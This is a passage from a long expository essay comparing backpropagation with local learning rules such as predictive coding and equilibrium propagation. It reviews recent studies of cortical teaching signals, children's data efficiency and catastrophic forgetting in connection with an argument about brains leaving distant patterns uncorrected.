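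In predictive coding, the river neuron first settles from 1 to 0.67. The smell is now stronger than predicted, so the smell weight rises and offsets most of the fall in the sight weight. When the weight changes are small, the expectation of salmon falls only a seventh as much as the expectation of sound.

Song and colleagues found similar advantages in larger simulations. In an image classifier with 15 layers, test error fell faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the difference was greater in deeper networks. Prospective configuration also did better when:

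- the weights changed after every example;
- training data were scarce;
- training alternated between two groups of five classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures;
- the meanings of some outputs changed regularly.

Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and three simple reinforcement-learning tasks also showed an advantage.

They then used data from existing experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. In a later test, participants met the "blue" push on a red background. Their next movements on a blue background changed, although blue had not appeared in that test.

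A small predictive-coding network reproduced this. Feedback activated the hidden neuron for the blue context, so the local rule changed the weights leading from that neuron. Backpropagation did not change those weights because it used the activities from before the feedback, when the neuron was inactive.

The other experiment used brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to bring a reward. Occasionally, the better option became the worse one. When one choice went unrewarded, a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex indicated that participants now expected more from the other. A predictive-coding network with one hidden neuron representing which option was better reproduced this pattern, but the same network trained by backpropagation did not.

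More abstract models had already explained both sets of data, and Song and colleagues built their main networks around the structure of each task. Larger, more general networks also reproduced the results on movement. This shows that settling can produce such behaviour, but other mechanisms might too. In Oxford University's *Study shows that the way the brain learns is different*, the lead researcher, Rafal Bogacz, acknowledges a big gap between abstract models of settling and the known anatomy of the brain.

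### Why the signal fades with depth

In *Error Highways*, Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026) distinguish two ways the error weakens as it travels back through a deep network. One of them remains after the network has settled. On the settled chain, each error is half the next because w2 and w3 are both 0.5, and ten more such weights would make the error about 1,000 times smaller. The error weakens in the same way in backpropagation, so this does not count as delay under the earlier definition.

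The error also weakens during settling, because the step size shrinks it each time it first reaches a new layer. With steps of 0.1, the first signal to arrive ten layers back is at most about a ten-billionth of the original, leaving aside the effect of the weights. Computers often store numbers with too little precision to register such a small change in an activity near 1.

Goemaere and colleagues found that the signal in a predictive coding network stalls at one layer before jumping to the next. In a 20-layer linear network processing handwritten digits, the signal took about 30 steps to advance 9 layers and nearly 100 to cross the whole network. Some deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

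It is also hard to tell when a network has settled. The μPC study found that the energy of deeper networks becomes much steeper in some directions than in others. The activities move slowly along the shallow directions, which can make the network look settled when it isn't. Many programs run a fixed number of steps. If those steps end before any signal reaches the early layers, the weights in those layers are unpressed. If only a weak signal has arrived, the weights are delayed.

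Goemaere and colleagues suggest that only examples the network gets badly wrong may produce a signal strong enough to reach the early layers, so that different layers learn from different examples. This is much closer to orthonormal's claim about low-salience errors than anything in Hebbian or forward-forward learning. But Goemaere and colleagues attribute this problem to digital simulation and argue that a physical system that changes continuously, such as the brain, would not have it. Noise in nerve cells might still mask small errors, but these simulations do not test that.

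### Training deeper networks

The μPC method scales the signals in each layer according to the network's width and depth, so that activities neither vanish nor explode. Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 128 layers with skip connections. The networks classified about 98% of handwritten digits correctly after five passes through the data, and about 89% of Fashion-MNIST images after fewer than 15. Each network used as many settling steps as it had hidden layers. With only one step, accuracy was lower and fell with depth.

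A 128-layer network can classify images accurately even if many of its layers learned little. Mohammadi and Ororbia found that in a 64-layer network trained with μPC, the error needed thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers. They argue that skip connections carry the input past middle layers that hardly change.

Mohammadi and Ororbia add feedback connections that carry the output error directly to selected hidden layers at every settling step. They left out skip connections, so the input could reach the output only by passing through every layer. Their method trained networks of up to 128 layers on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy depended little on depth. Without the added feedback, the networks performed at chance, and learning became stable as they increased its strength.

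Goemaere and colleagues kept the energy the same but changed how the computer minimizes it. Their method, ePC, adjusts the errors directly and calculates the activities from them. On the chain, the predicted output becomes

w3 · (w2 · (w1 · x + e1) + e2)

Since e1 now affects the output directly, the program can calculate at once how e1 should change. After one step of 0.1, e1 is −0.025 instead of zero. In the 20-layer test, ePC reached the same settled state over 100 times faster than ordinary predictive coding. The weight changes are still local, but settling no longer is, because it uses the same backward calculation of derivatives as backpropagation.

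The difference in accuracy was large in deeper networks. These results are for CIFAR-10, with squared error as the loss:

| Network | Ordinary predictive coding | ePC | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 86.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| VGG-7 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| VGG-9 | 76.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |

The number in each network's name is its number of layers. The first ResNet-18 figure comes from an earlier study, because Goemaere and colleagues could not train that network stably with ordinary predictive coding. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 scored 68.5% with ePC and 69.9% with backpropagation. The best settings for ePC tended to make it approximate backpropagation, so these results are weak evidence that full settling helps.

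*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the standard method's performance declines beyond roughly seven layers, and proposes networks with loops as a solution. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used equilibrium propagation instead and brought a 10-layer predictive-coding network close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet.

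*A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, November 2026) replaces the layer-by-layer relay with a central controller that sends the output error to every hidden layer at once. On the chain, h1 would receive w3 · w2 · e3 without waiting for e2. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the controller behaves exactly like predictive coding. With two, as on the chain, it settles to the same state along a different trajectory. In deeper linear networks, the settled states differed by about 10⁻⁷ with six layers and 10⁻² with eight.

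Moving the output towards the target in several smaller stages reduced the differences in nonlinear networks. Networks that the controller trained this way classified 97.3% of handwritten digits correctly. When Fayyazi and colleagues transferred the weights to an ordinary predictive-coding network, it classified 97.5% correctly. Ordinary predictive coding gained most of the same benefit when it also approached the target in stages. The controller requires the product of all the weights between a layer and the output, which makes weight transport even harder. Its inventors doubt that a brain would use the exact values.

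Predictive coding and a central controller look almost the same once activity has settled, so Fayyazi and colleagues propose distinguishing them by timing. Researchers would disturb one stage of a processing pathway in the brain and record when earlier stages respond. Under predictive coding, the stage just before the disturbed one should respond immediately, whereas with a central controller, earlier stages should respond only after the disturbance has reached the output.

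## Equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding matches backpropagation closely when the target disturbs the network only slightly. Equilibrium propagation is built around that condition. It pulls the output weakly towards the target (*nudging*) instead of holding it there, and uses the small shifts this causes in the rest of the network. Scellier and Bengio (2017) introduced the method in *Equilibrium Propagation* and proved that, as the strength of the pull approaches zero, the local shifts give the exact gradient of the whole network's loss.

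### Two settled states

The method applies to networks whose activities settle by lowering an energy E. Each training example takes two phases. In the free phase, the network has only the input, and the output it settles on is its answer. In the nudged phase, it settles again, this time by lowering a total energy

F = E + β · C

where C is the loss at the output and β is the strength of the nudge. The extra term pushes only the output neurons. But the neurons connected to them shift in response, then the neurons connected to those, until the whole network comes to rest in a slightly different state.

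Each weight then changes by

Δw = −(η/β) · (∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state)

The term ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the energy changes with w while all activities stay fixed. It depends only on quantities present at that connection. Scellier and Bengio used a Hopfield network, in which the connection between two neurons has the same strength in both directions. In this network, ∂E/∂w is minus the product of the two neurons' firing rates, so learning follows Hebb's rule in the nudged state and its reverse in the free state. Both phases use the same neurons and connections, without a separate circuit for errors.

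### Why a local difference equals a global gradient

Settling carries the output's influence to every neuron, so the activities beside a distant weight depend on the target. They depend on it in the right proportion because influence in these networks is equal in both directions, as Kendall (2026) explains in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*. In the three-weight chain with the predictive coding energy, a small steady push on h1 moves the settled output by 0.25 times the strength of the push, and the same push on the output moves h1 by the same amount. The gradient for w1 depends on how strongly h1 affects the output, and nudging provides this number by measuring how strongly the output affects h1.

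The general proof uses F*, the value of the total energy F after settling. At a settled state, small changes in the activities don't affect F, so F* changes with w at the rate ∂E/∂w and with β at the rate C. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, the rate at which ∂E/∂w changes with β equals the rate at which C changes with w. When β is zero, this rate is the gradient of the loss.

### Nudging the chain

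In the chain's free state, h1 is 1, the output is 0.25 and every prediction error is zero. A nudge of strength 0.1 towards the target of −0.75 moves the output to 0.134 and h1 to 0.978. The prediction error at h1 is then −0.0221. Dividing this by the nudge strength gives a change of −0.221 for w1, before multiplication by the learning rate. The exact value is −0.25.

A second nudge in the opposite direction improves the estimate because most of the distortion cancels. With β = −0.1, the output moves away from the target, to 0.401, and h1 rises to 1.029. Half the difference between the two nudged states, divided by 0.1, gives −0.254.

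| Weight | One-sided nudge | Two-sided nudge | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | −0.221 | −0.254 | −0.25 |
| w2 | −0.432 | −0.512 | −0.5 |
| w3 | −0.393 | −0.526 | −0.5 |

With two-sided nudges of strength 0.01, the estimate for w1 agrees with backpropagation to three decimal places.

A finite one-sided nudge exactly follows the gradient of a quantity slightly different from the loss. Kerjan and colleagues describe this quantity as the difference in total energy between the nudged and free states, divided by β. On the chain, it equals the loss divided by 1 + 1.3125β. Here 1.3125 is the factor s from predictive coding, where the energy was the loss divided by s. Weak nudging therefore weakens the tendency to increase s, which made some predictive-coding updates raise the loss.

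### Nudging against clamping

Researchers usually train predictive coding networks by *clamping*, which means fixing the output at the target or part of the way towards it. Unlike a nudged output, a clamped output can't respond to the rest of the network.

Clamping gives updates that differ from the gradient even when it moves the output only a tiny fraction of the way to its target. On the chain, every update is then 1/s, or 0.76, times its correct size. With a single output, a larger learning rate would compensate. With several outputs, clamping can also change their relative influence and therefore the direction of the update. Clamping also fixes the loss function, whereas nudging works with any differentiable loss.

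Kerjan and colleagues compared nudging with clamping in a five-layer convolutional network. The two performed about equally well on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, nudging did significantly better than clamping when it used cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network gives the correct label. One-sided nudging towards the target did not have this advantage. Nudging away from the target, or in a direction chosen at random for each example, worked about as well as two-sided nudging.

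The choice of loss affected the error rate much more than the choice between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation. On the small ImageNet images, equilibrium propagation misclassified 70.8% with squared error and 60.0% with cross-entropy, while backpropagation misclassified 70.7% and 59.8%.

### Full-size ImageNet

In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues reported the first use of equilibrium propagation on full-size ImageNet (1.28 million images). They trained a 10-layer convolutional predictive coding network. After training, it works like an ordinary network, so comparing it with one trained by backpropagation isolates the effect of the training method well.

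| Training method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation, two-sided | 33.81% | 13.23% |
| Equilibrium propagation, random direction | 34.73% | 14.02% |
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% |

Adding skip connections gave almost the same result, a top-5 error of 13.32% against 12.1% for backpropagation.

Much of the work went into making the network settle. Updating all layers at once did not work well, so the program alternated between even and odd layers. In the five-layer network, accuracy hardly depended on the nudge strength between 0.0002 and 0.1, as long as the network had at least four rounds to settle. About as many rounds as layers worked best, which gave the nudge time to reach the input. The nudged state often had a higher total energy than the free state, so it was not generally the state of lowest energy. This doesn't affect the proof, which requires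 only that the activities have stopped changing.

The method is slow on ordinary computers. Two-sided training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. Physical hardware that settled by itself could avoid this slowdown, but Kerjan and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether hardware could efficiently implement the predictive coding energy or their settling procedure. They conclude that the difficulty of scaling up other physical systems may come more from the systems themselves than from equilibrium propagation.

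### Deeper networks and physical devices

Hopfield networks are closer to physical devices but harder to train, because signals run both ways even in the free phase. In their original tests on handwritten digits, Scellier and Bengio needed 20 steps for the free phase to settle with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. The networks made no errors on the training images and misclassified 2% to 3% of new ones.

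In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, Vinayak and Srinivasan (2025) trained a Hopfield network with 13 sets of weights and skip connections. It classified 93.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.8% for a similar network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than backpropagation, at 71.1% against 75.1%. Without the skip connections, the loss barely fell.

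Equilibrium propagation left smaller weights than backpropagation did, and they approached zero in the later layers. Vinayak and Srinivasan attribute this difference to different optimization objectives, but the networks also differed in design. The backpropagation network had no feedback connections and used batch normalization, which rescales activities during training.

Liu and Chen (2025), in *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation*, made settling faster by weakening the feedback connections to a tenth or a hundredth of their usual strength. Their network with three hidden layers needed 18 free steps instead of the 180 in earlier work, and matched backpropagation's 98.4% accuracy on handwritten digits. Feedback that was too weak lowered accuracy in deeper networks, apparently because too little of the error signal reached the early layers, so they added skip connections to compensate.

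Researchers have built physical versions of equilibrium propagation, but only at very small scales. Kerjan and colleagues list experiments with it and its variants in networks of resistors, networks of memristors (electronic components whose resistance depends on past current), elastic networks, and a machine from the company D-Wave that settles into low-energy states. Laborieux and Zenke (2023) write in *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* that early hardware results suggest such devices could cut the energy needed for training by a factor of 10,000.

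### What this does to the argument about slack

When nudging is weak and the network settles completely, the average update u equals −ηg for every weight, however far it is from the output. No weight is then unpressed or delayed, just as under backpropagation. A network can therefore learn locally, as premise 1 of orthonormal's argument states, while premise 2 is false of it because rare errors do correct patterns far upstream.

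High accuracy alone doesn't show that distant layers learned, so Liu and Chen also froze the lower layers of their networks. They found that matching backpropagation required those layers to learn.

Someone who thinks the brain has slack can reply that the proof describes an idealized network. The proof requires activities to settle almost completely, synapses to register small differences accurately, and connected neurons to influence each other equally. Any of these conditions might fail in a brain.

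If the chain settles in steps of 0.1 under a one-sided nudge of strength 0.1, after ten steps the error beside w3 has reached 66% of its final size and the error beside w1 only 7%. Updating the weights at that point would delay learning in w1. Something similar may have happened in the original experiments, where Scellier and Bengio had to give the earliest weights of their deepest network a learning rate 64 times that of the last ones. The theory does not call for this difference, and they suspected that imprecise settling made it necessary.

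Different learning rates or more time might be enough to fix this. Scellier and Bengio stopped the nudged phase after four to eight steps, before the network had fully settled, and it still learned. A brain would need to hold its input and the nudge steady for long enough, but Scellier and Bengio acknowledge that a brain's inputs keep changing.

The two nudged values of h1 on the chain differ by 0.051. If each reading of h1 had a typical random error of 0.05, the difference would have a typical error of 0.07, which is larger than the difference itself. Weakening the nudge tenfold would make the difference ten times smaller, and averaging out the same random error would then take 100 times as many readings.

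As in perturbation learning, the noise averages out over many readings, so it neither prevents nor delays the training of any weight. It matters most for rare errors. *Harnessing uncertainty when learning through Equilibrium Propagation in neural networks* (2025) simulated noisy measurements and found that a limited amount of noise even improved training. When the uncertainty was large, taking enough samples of the network's state ensured that learning converged.

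Stronger nudges also help, because tiny ones give weak signals. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) proves that in systems with thermal noise, learning from a nudge of any size follows the exact gradient of a difference in free energy, a quantity that combines energy and randomness. However, learning then reduces this difference, which is not exactly the original loss.

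### When connections are unequal

The requirement of equal influence is another form of the weight transport problem, and Scellier and Bengio called it "a troubling issue". If errors on the chain return from h2 to h1 through a connection of strength −0.5 instead of 0.5, w1 changes by +0.25 instead of −0.25, even with complete settling and a vanishingly weak nudge, so w1 is unpressed.

Laborieux and Zenke found that networks that start with equal connections in both directions lose this symmetry during training if each direction learns separately. They added a term to the loss that penalizes unequal influence between neurons, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.4% to 84.3%, compared with 88.6% for a network with perfectly symmetric connections. The term also helped when the output fed back only to the first hidden layer, so neurons don't need matching pairs of connections. But the most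 accurate version of their method requires activities that oscillate in the complex plane, which is hard to interpret biologically.

Weight decay can also make the forward and backward weights equal, as it can in predictive coding. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets* (2020) combines weight decay with identical updates for both sets of weights.

*Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues, 2026) recovers the exact gradient even when the connections between two neurons differ in each direction. During the nudged phase, it adds a force to each neuron that reverses the effect of this asymmetry. In a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the method reached 89.7% accuracy, while an older method that ignored the asymmetry ended at 10%, which is chance level. A related version with two copies of every neuron reached 90.7%, the same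 as backpropagation.

The force depends only on neurons that share a connection, but calculating it requires the strength of that connection in both directions. In a network with only forward connections, the correction amounts to adding matching backward connections for the nudged phase, so the hardware has to contain them. Scurria and colleagues leave open what physical mechanism could produce the force.

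Kendall shows that symmetry can also exist where the equations don't suggest it. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model describes in simple terms how a nerve cell fires, with one variable for voltage and another for recovery. These variables affect each other in opposite ways, so the full system is not symmetric. But if the connections between cells are symmetric and the network is in a steady state, the voltages respond equally to one another. A simulated network with five hidden layers misclassified 2.8% of handwritten digits, using a strong nudge of 0.9.

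A settling network can also learn without following the gradient. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) lets a network with unequal connections settle while the input and the correct answer both influence it, then strengthens the resulting pattern with a local rule. This worked on a harder variant of the handwritten-digit task. A brain that learned this way would also settle and change its synapses locally, but the equilibrium propagation proof would not guarantee that distant synapses received the right corrections.

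## How far a correction reaches in the brain

With equilibrium propagation, a network can learn locally and still correct distant connections, provided that its activity settles and connected units influence each other equally. Experiments haven't yet established whether the cortex, the layered outer part of the brain, does anything similar. So far they show that individual cortical neurons receive their own teaching signals, but they haven't followed such a signal back through many steps.

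### Feedback as a source of gradients

In 2020 Lillicrap and colleagues argued that the cortex could approximate gradients without sending errors back as separate signals. When feedback connections, which are common throughout the cortex, carry information about the correct answer, they change the activity of earlier neurons, and a synapse could use that change as a local estimate of its error. Song and colleagues' prospective configuration relies on a similar shift in activity before synapses change.

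*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) proposes a circuit for spreading corrections through the cortex. It centres on the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the back of the cortex. Many ordinary connections from higher cortical areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a burst through a few very strong connections from a lower area replaces the prediction with what actually happened. The pulvinar sends both patterns, one after the other, back to the areas that made the prediction. Any difference between them then spreads through the cortex's two-way connections, and each synapse changes according to how the activity beside it shifted.

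O'Reilly suggests that the synapse doesn't have to store the prediction until the outcome arrives, because two enzymes compete there. One strengthens the synapse and responds quickly, so it mostly reflects the outcome. The other weakens the synapse and responds slowly, so it still partly reflects the prediction. If activity rises from the prediction phase to the outcome phase, the synapse gets stronger.

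O'Reilly reports a test of this idea by Jang and colleagues (2026). They made the sending and receiving neurons in a laboratory preparation fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or a different rate for another 100 milliseconds, and repeated the pattern ten times.

| Rate in the first half | Rate in the second half | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | Stronger |
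| 50 per second | 25 per second | Weaker |
| 25 per second | 25 per second | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | No net change |

Hebb's rule predicts the most strengthening in the last row, where both neurons were most active. The experiment therefore suggests that synapses can detect the kind of difference that equilibrium propagation uses. It doesn't show how far such a difference travels, because the experimenters drove both neurons directly.

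In O'Reilly's circuit, the outcome phase lasts about 100 milliseconds. If the circuit works as described and a correction takes 10 milliseconds to cross each connection, it could cross about ten connections before the next prediction begins. That is more than the few steps orthonormal had in mind, but fewer than twenty. The pulvinar also connects directly with many higher areas, so an area far from the senses may be only a step or two from where the outcome arrives.

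O'Reilly argues largely by elimination that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, because it is the only learning method known to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence. This shouldn't persuade someone who doubts that the brain corrects itself as thoroughly as backpropagation does, since the brain might reach the same abilities in another way.

### A separate signal for each neuron

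Error signals are hard to look for in a brain because researchers rarely know what a given neuron contributes to behaviour. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. They picked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. If the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

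The experimenters set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed about half the time by chance. From the ninth day on, the six mice succeeded in more than three quarters of trials on average. They learned mainly by reducing activity in the group that turned the pattern the wrong way.

Francioni and colleagues looked for the teaching signal in the *dendrites*, the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. They measured activity near the cell body and far out along the same branch, then calculated whether the outer signal was larger or smaller than expected from the inner one. When the error was shrinking, the outer signal was relatively large in neurons that turned the pattern towards the target and relatively small in the others. When the error was growing, this reversed. The result held in all six mice. A reward signal broadcast to the whole brain would have affected both groups the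 same way.

The signals were noisy. A classifier given the dendritic measurements could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy and whether a trial was about to succeed with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the signals seem to matter for learning. When the experimenters activated cells that inhibit the outer dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning broke down. The inhibition also made the neurons less active overall. The experimenters recalibrated the task to allow for that, but losing the teaching signal may not have been the only reason learning broke down.

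According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *Nature* published the study in February 2026, and its senior researcher, Mark Harnett, called it the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The result is half of what is needed to refute premise 1. The signal matched each neuron's own share of the error, but the neurons controlled the screen directly, so there was no distance between them and the output, and they would be at y on the three-weight chain.

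Some neurons outside the two groups, whose activity was correlated with one of the groups, had dendritic signals that followed the same pattern. A few of these might influence the chosen neurons from upstream, but correlation can't establish that. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the dendritic signal comes from, and whether the cortex calculates errors separately at each stage or passes them from one stage to the next. A stronger test would be to look for opposing signals in neurons that affect the screen only through several other neurons.

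The experiment doesn't test premise 2 either. The screen updated up to 15 times a second and the mice were thirsty, so the errors were neither rare nor easy to ignore.

### Two rules in one neuron

William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama found that different parts of a single neuron follow different learning rules. They tracked individual synapses in mice that were learning a new behaviour, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*. The abstract in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) gives two rules for neurons in the upper layers of motor cortex. On the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain, a synapse tended to strengthen when it was active together with its neighbours. On the basal dendrites, near the cell body, a synapse tended to strengthen when it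 was active as the neuron fired. Stopping the neuron from firing reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but made no difference on the apical ones.

This supports the literal reading of premise 1, since both rules use signals within a single cell, but it doesn't limit how far away those signals originate. Apical dendrites receive much of the cortex's feedback, so the activity of neighbouring synapses could carry information about a distant error, and a synapse that responds only to its neighbours could still help relay that information.

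Finding where learning takes place is harder still. In a row of neurons like the one in orthonormal's argument, those nearest the error should change first. But when animals learn a movement in less than an hour, the correlations among motor cortex neurons stay largely the same, so some researchers infer that most of the learning happens in upstream areas. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* points out that cortical synapses can change within seconds in a dish, so motor cortex might be changing too.

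### Attention, replay and dopamine

A correction may also reach distant neurons without a slow cascade. Orthonormal allowed that this could happen if the brain stores an important event in memory and recalling it later spreads the change.

The storage step has good support. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how the hippocampus, which is essential for memories of events, can learn without repetition. A single long electrical surge in a neuron's outer dendrites strengthens inputs active within a few seconds before or after it. The surge depends on conditions such as strong inputs, reduced inhibition and suitable chemical signals, and can occur when an animal explores a new place. An error the animal barely notices may not meet these conditions, which fits orthonormal's restriction to errors of low salience.

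In the example of the row of neurons, the twentieth neuron is more than 99% of the way to its corrected value after 60 occurrences. If each recall counts as another occurrence, replaying a memory every night for two months would be enough to get it there. But if ordinary experience then undoes nine tenths of each neuron's change, as in the version of the example with lasting slack, the correction soon shrinks to a tenth of its size. Replay can therefore carry a correction to a distant neuron, but the correction stays there only if replay continues or the experiences that favour the old pattern change.

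Rapid learning may also occur in the cortex. O'Reilly cites evidence that neurons in its main output layer can learn quickly when their outer dendrites are active. He proposes that signals from the thalamus could direct this learning across most of the cortex, even in the first visual area. In his account, this quickly changes how the brain uses its existing representations, which themselves change slowly. In the hippocampus, such changes are mostly temporary. If he is right, one bad experience could change how a person acts while the patterns behind the mistake stayed much the same. This is close to what Kokotajlo described with the joke that fell flat.

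Dopamine and other *neuromodulators*, chemicals the brain releases over wide areas, reach distant synapses as directly as near ones. An active synapse keeps a chemical mark, called an *eligibility trace*, for up to several seconds, and a later burst of dopamine can turn the mark into a lasting change. The trace shows only that the synapse was active, not whether it caused a mistake, so a broadcast signal can also change synapses that just happened to be active beforehand. Harnett calls learning from such a signal inefficient.

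### Why people need less data

Kokotajlo's doubt about slow corrections amounts to an objection that orthonormal's argument implies people should need more examples than language models do, when people seem to need fewer.

Orthonormal replied that people don't learn only by passing data through a network in one direction. Attention also makes patterns far from the senses interact and become more consistent with one another, so people can keep learning even when a rare event provides little direct correction. Orthonormal suggested that introspection may exist partly for this purpose. People could therefore learn from less data, while a language model might still end up with some parts more thoroughly optimized.

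This reply answers the objection but narrows the argument, because the more attention corrects distant patterns, the less unoptimized structure it leaves in them. The argument then holds only for patterns that attention rarely reaches, which may exclude many of the beliefs and desires that people think about most.

*Baby Scale* (2026) estimates that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, whereas developers often train language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, or 10,000 to 1 million times as many. That ratio overstates how much more efficiently children learn, since a large model also learns far more facts than any child.

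Small models allow a fairer comparison. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) finds that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently match people on any test of syntax. More data helps less than one might expect. On a standard grammar test, the best GPT-type model scored 75% after training on 100 million words, while a model with a different design scored 80% after only 10 million.

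Children also get better at learning. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. His model has an exponent, κ, which would be 1 if every hour of speech contributed equally. His estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. When a child's age increases by a tenth, the odds that the child says a given word are multiplied by 1.1^κ, so they rise by a tenth if κ is 1 and nearly triple if κ is 10.6. For language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1.

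Frank suggests that older children have better memories, process speech faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. None of these explanations requires corrections to reach farther in a brain than in a network trained by backpropagation. The data are correlational, so they can't identify the cause.

Part of the gap comes from how developers use backpropagation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that heavier penalties on large weights, larger models and averaging over several models could together cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised data efficiency to 12.9 times that of a standard baseline. They made 960 passes in total through 100 million tokens and combined the predictions of many models, each learning partly from an earlier one. Repeated passes resemble replay because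 both extract more from the same experience. A 13-fold improvement is still much smaller than the 10,000-fold gap.

The brain's data efficiency may also come partly from its size. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that larger networks learn more from each example, and very loosely estimates that the brain has about 1,000 times as many connections as GPT-3. A large enough brain could therefore learn from little data even with a worse learning rule than backpropagation. The essay also notes that language models can memorize whole pages after training on them once, which almost nobody can do. By that measure, backpropagation is the more data-efficient method, as one would expect from orthonormal's argument.

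These comparisons mostly concern words and grammar, which children encounter every day and often attend to. They show that the brain learns some things efficiently, which is evidence against a general claim that its deeper parts learn poorly. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the rare, unremarkable errors in premise 2, and a brain could learn slowly from those without losing its overall advantage.

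### What evolution supplies

Unlike most artificial networks, a newborn's brain doesn't start from random connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, cite spiders that build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth. Should the experience of a child's ancestors count as training data?

If it does, the genome can pass on only a little of it directly. *Lost in translation* calculates that the human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, and it is implausible that all of them describe the brain. At about 10 bits per word, 6 billion bits would equal 600 million words of text, less than a thousandth of what is used to train a large model. But a small amount of well-chosen information can save a lot of learning. Natural selection has filtered genetic changes over many generations, and a useful learning rule or a tendency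 to watch faces could save far more learning than its length in bits suggests.

The same figures limit how finely evolution can have optimized the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the information needed to specify the brain's wiring at up to 10¹⁵ bits, at least a million times what the genome contains. Genes therefore encode general rules for wiring instead of individual connections, and experience or chance must determine the rest. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional organization can't be the same in everyone. Some of that variation may be slack, mostly in the indifferent sense if different arrangements work equally well.

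### The cost of changing everything

One participant in the LessWrong exchange saw methods that restrict each update to part of a network as a way to keep old knowledge, and considered changing every weight close to a bug.

The chain shows how changing a weight can erase earlier learning. In the earlier example, 999 common inputs kept w1 near 1, even though a rare input pushed it away. If training continues on the rare input alone, with w2 and w3 fixed, w1 moves to −3 because the common inputs no longer counteract that push. The network then gets the rare input right, but its output for the common inputs changes from about −0.25, which was correct, to 0.75. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning *catastrophic forgetting*.

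Language models show the same effect when developers *finetune* them, that is, train a finished model further on new material. One remedy, sparse memory finetuning, adds a large table of memory entries to the model. Each piece of text uses only some of the entries, and training changes only those that the new material uses most heavily. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), models trained this way learned new facts about as well as models with all their weights updated, or better, and forgot much less. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting with sparse updates, whereas full finetuning severely damaged performance on school mathematics problems.

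Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) later found a trade-off in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, where they trained a small model to answer medical exam questions. Sparse updates raised its exam score by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of its earlier abilities within about one point of their starting values. Full finetuning raised the exam score more but clearly changed both measures.

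So there are good reasons for a brain not to change everything after every error. But sparse memory finetuning selects entries by their relevance to the new material, and still uses backpropagation to calculate how each should change. A limit based on distance would instead leave distant patterns uncorrected even if they had caused the error. The brain may protect old knowledge in another way, by learning at two speeds. In the theory that O'Reilly favours, the hippocampus learns single events quickly and the cortex learns slowly from many, so no one event can overwrite much of the knowledge stored in the cortex. Slow learning in the cortex would delay corrections near the error as well as far from it.

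## What backpropagation leaves unoptimized

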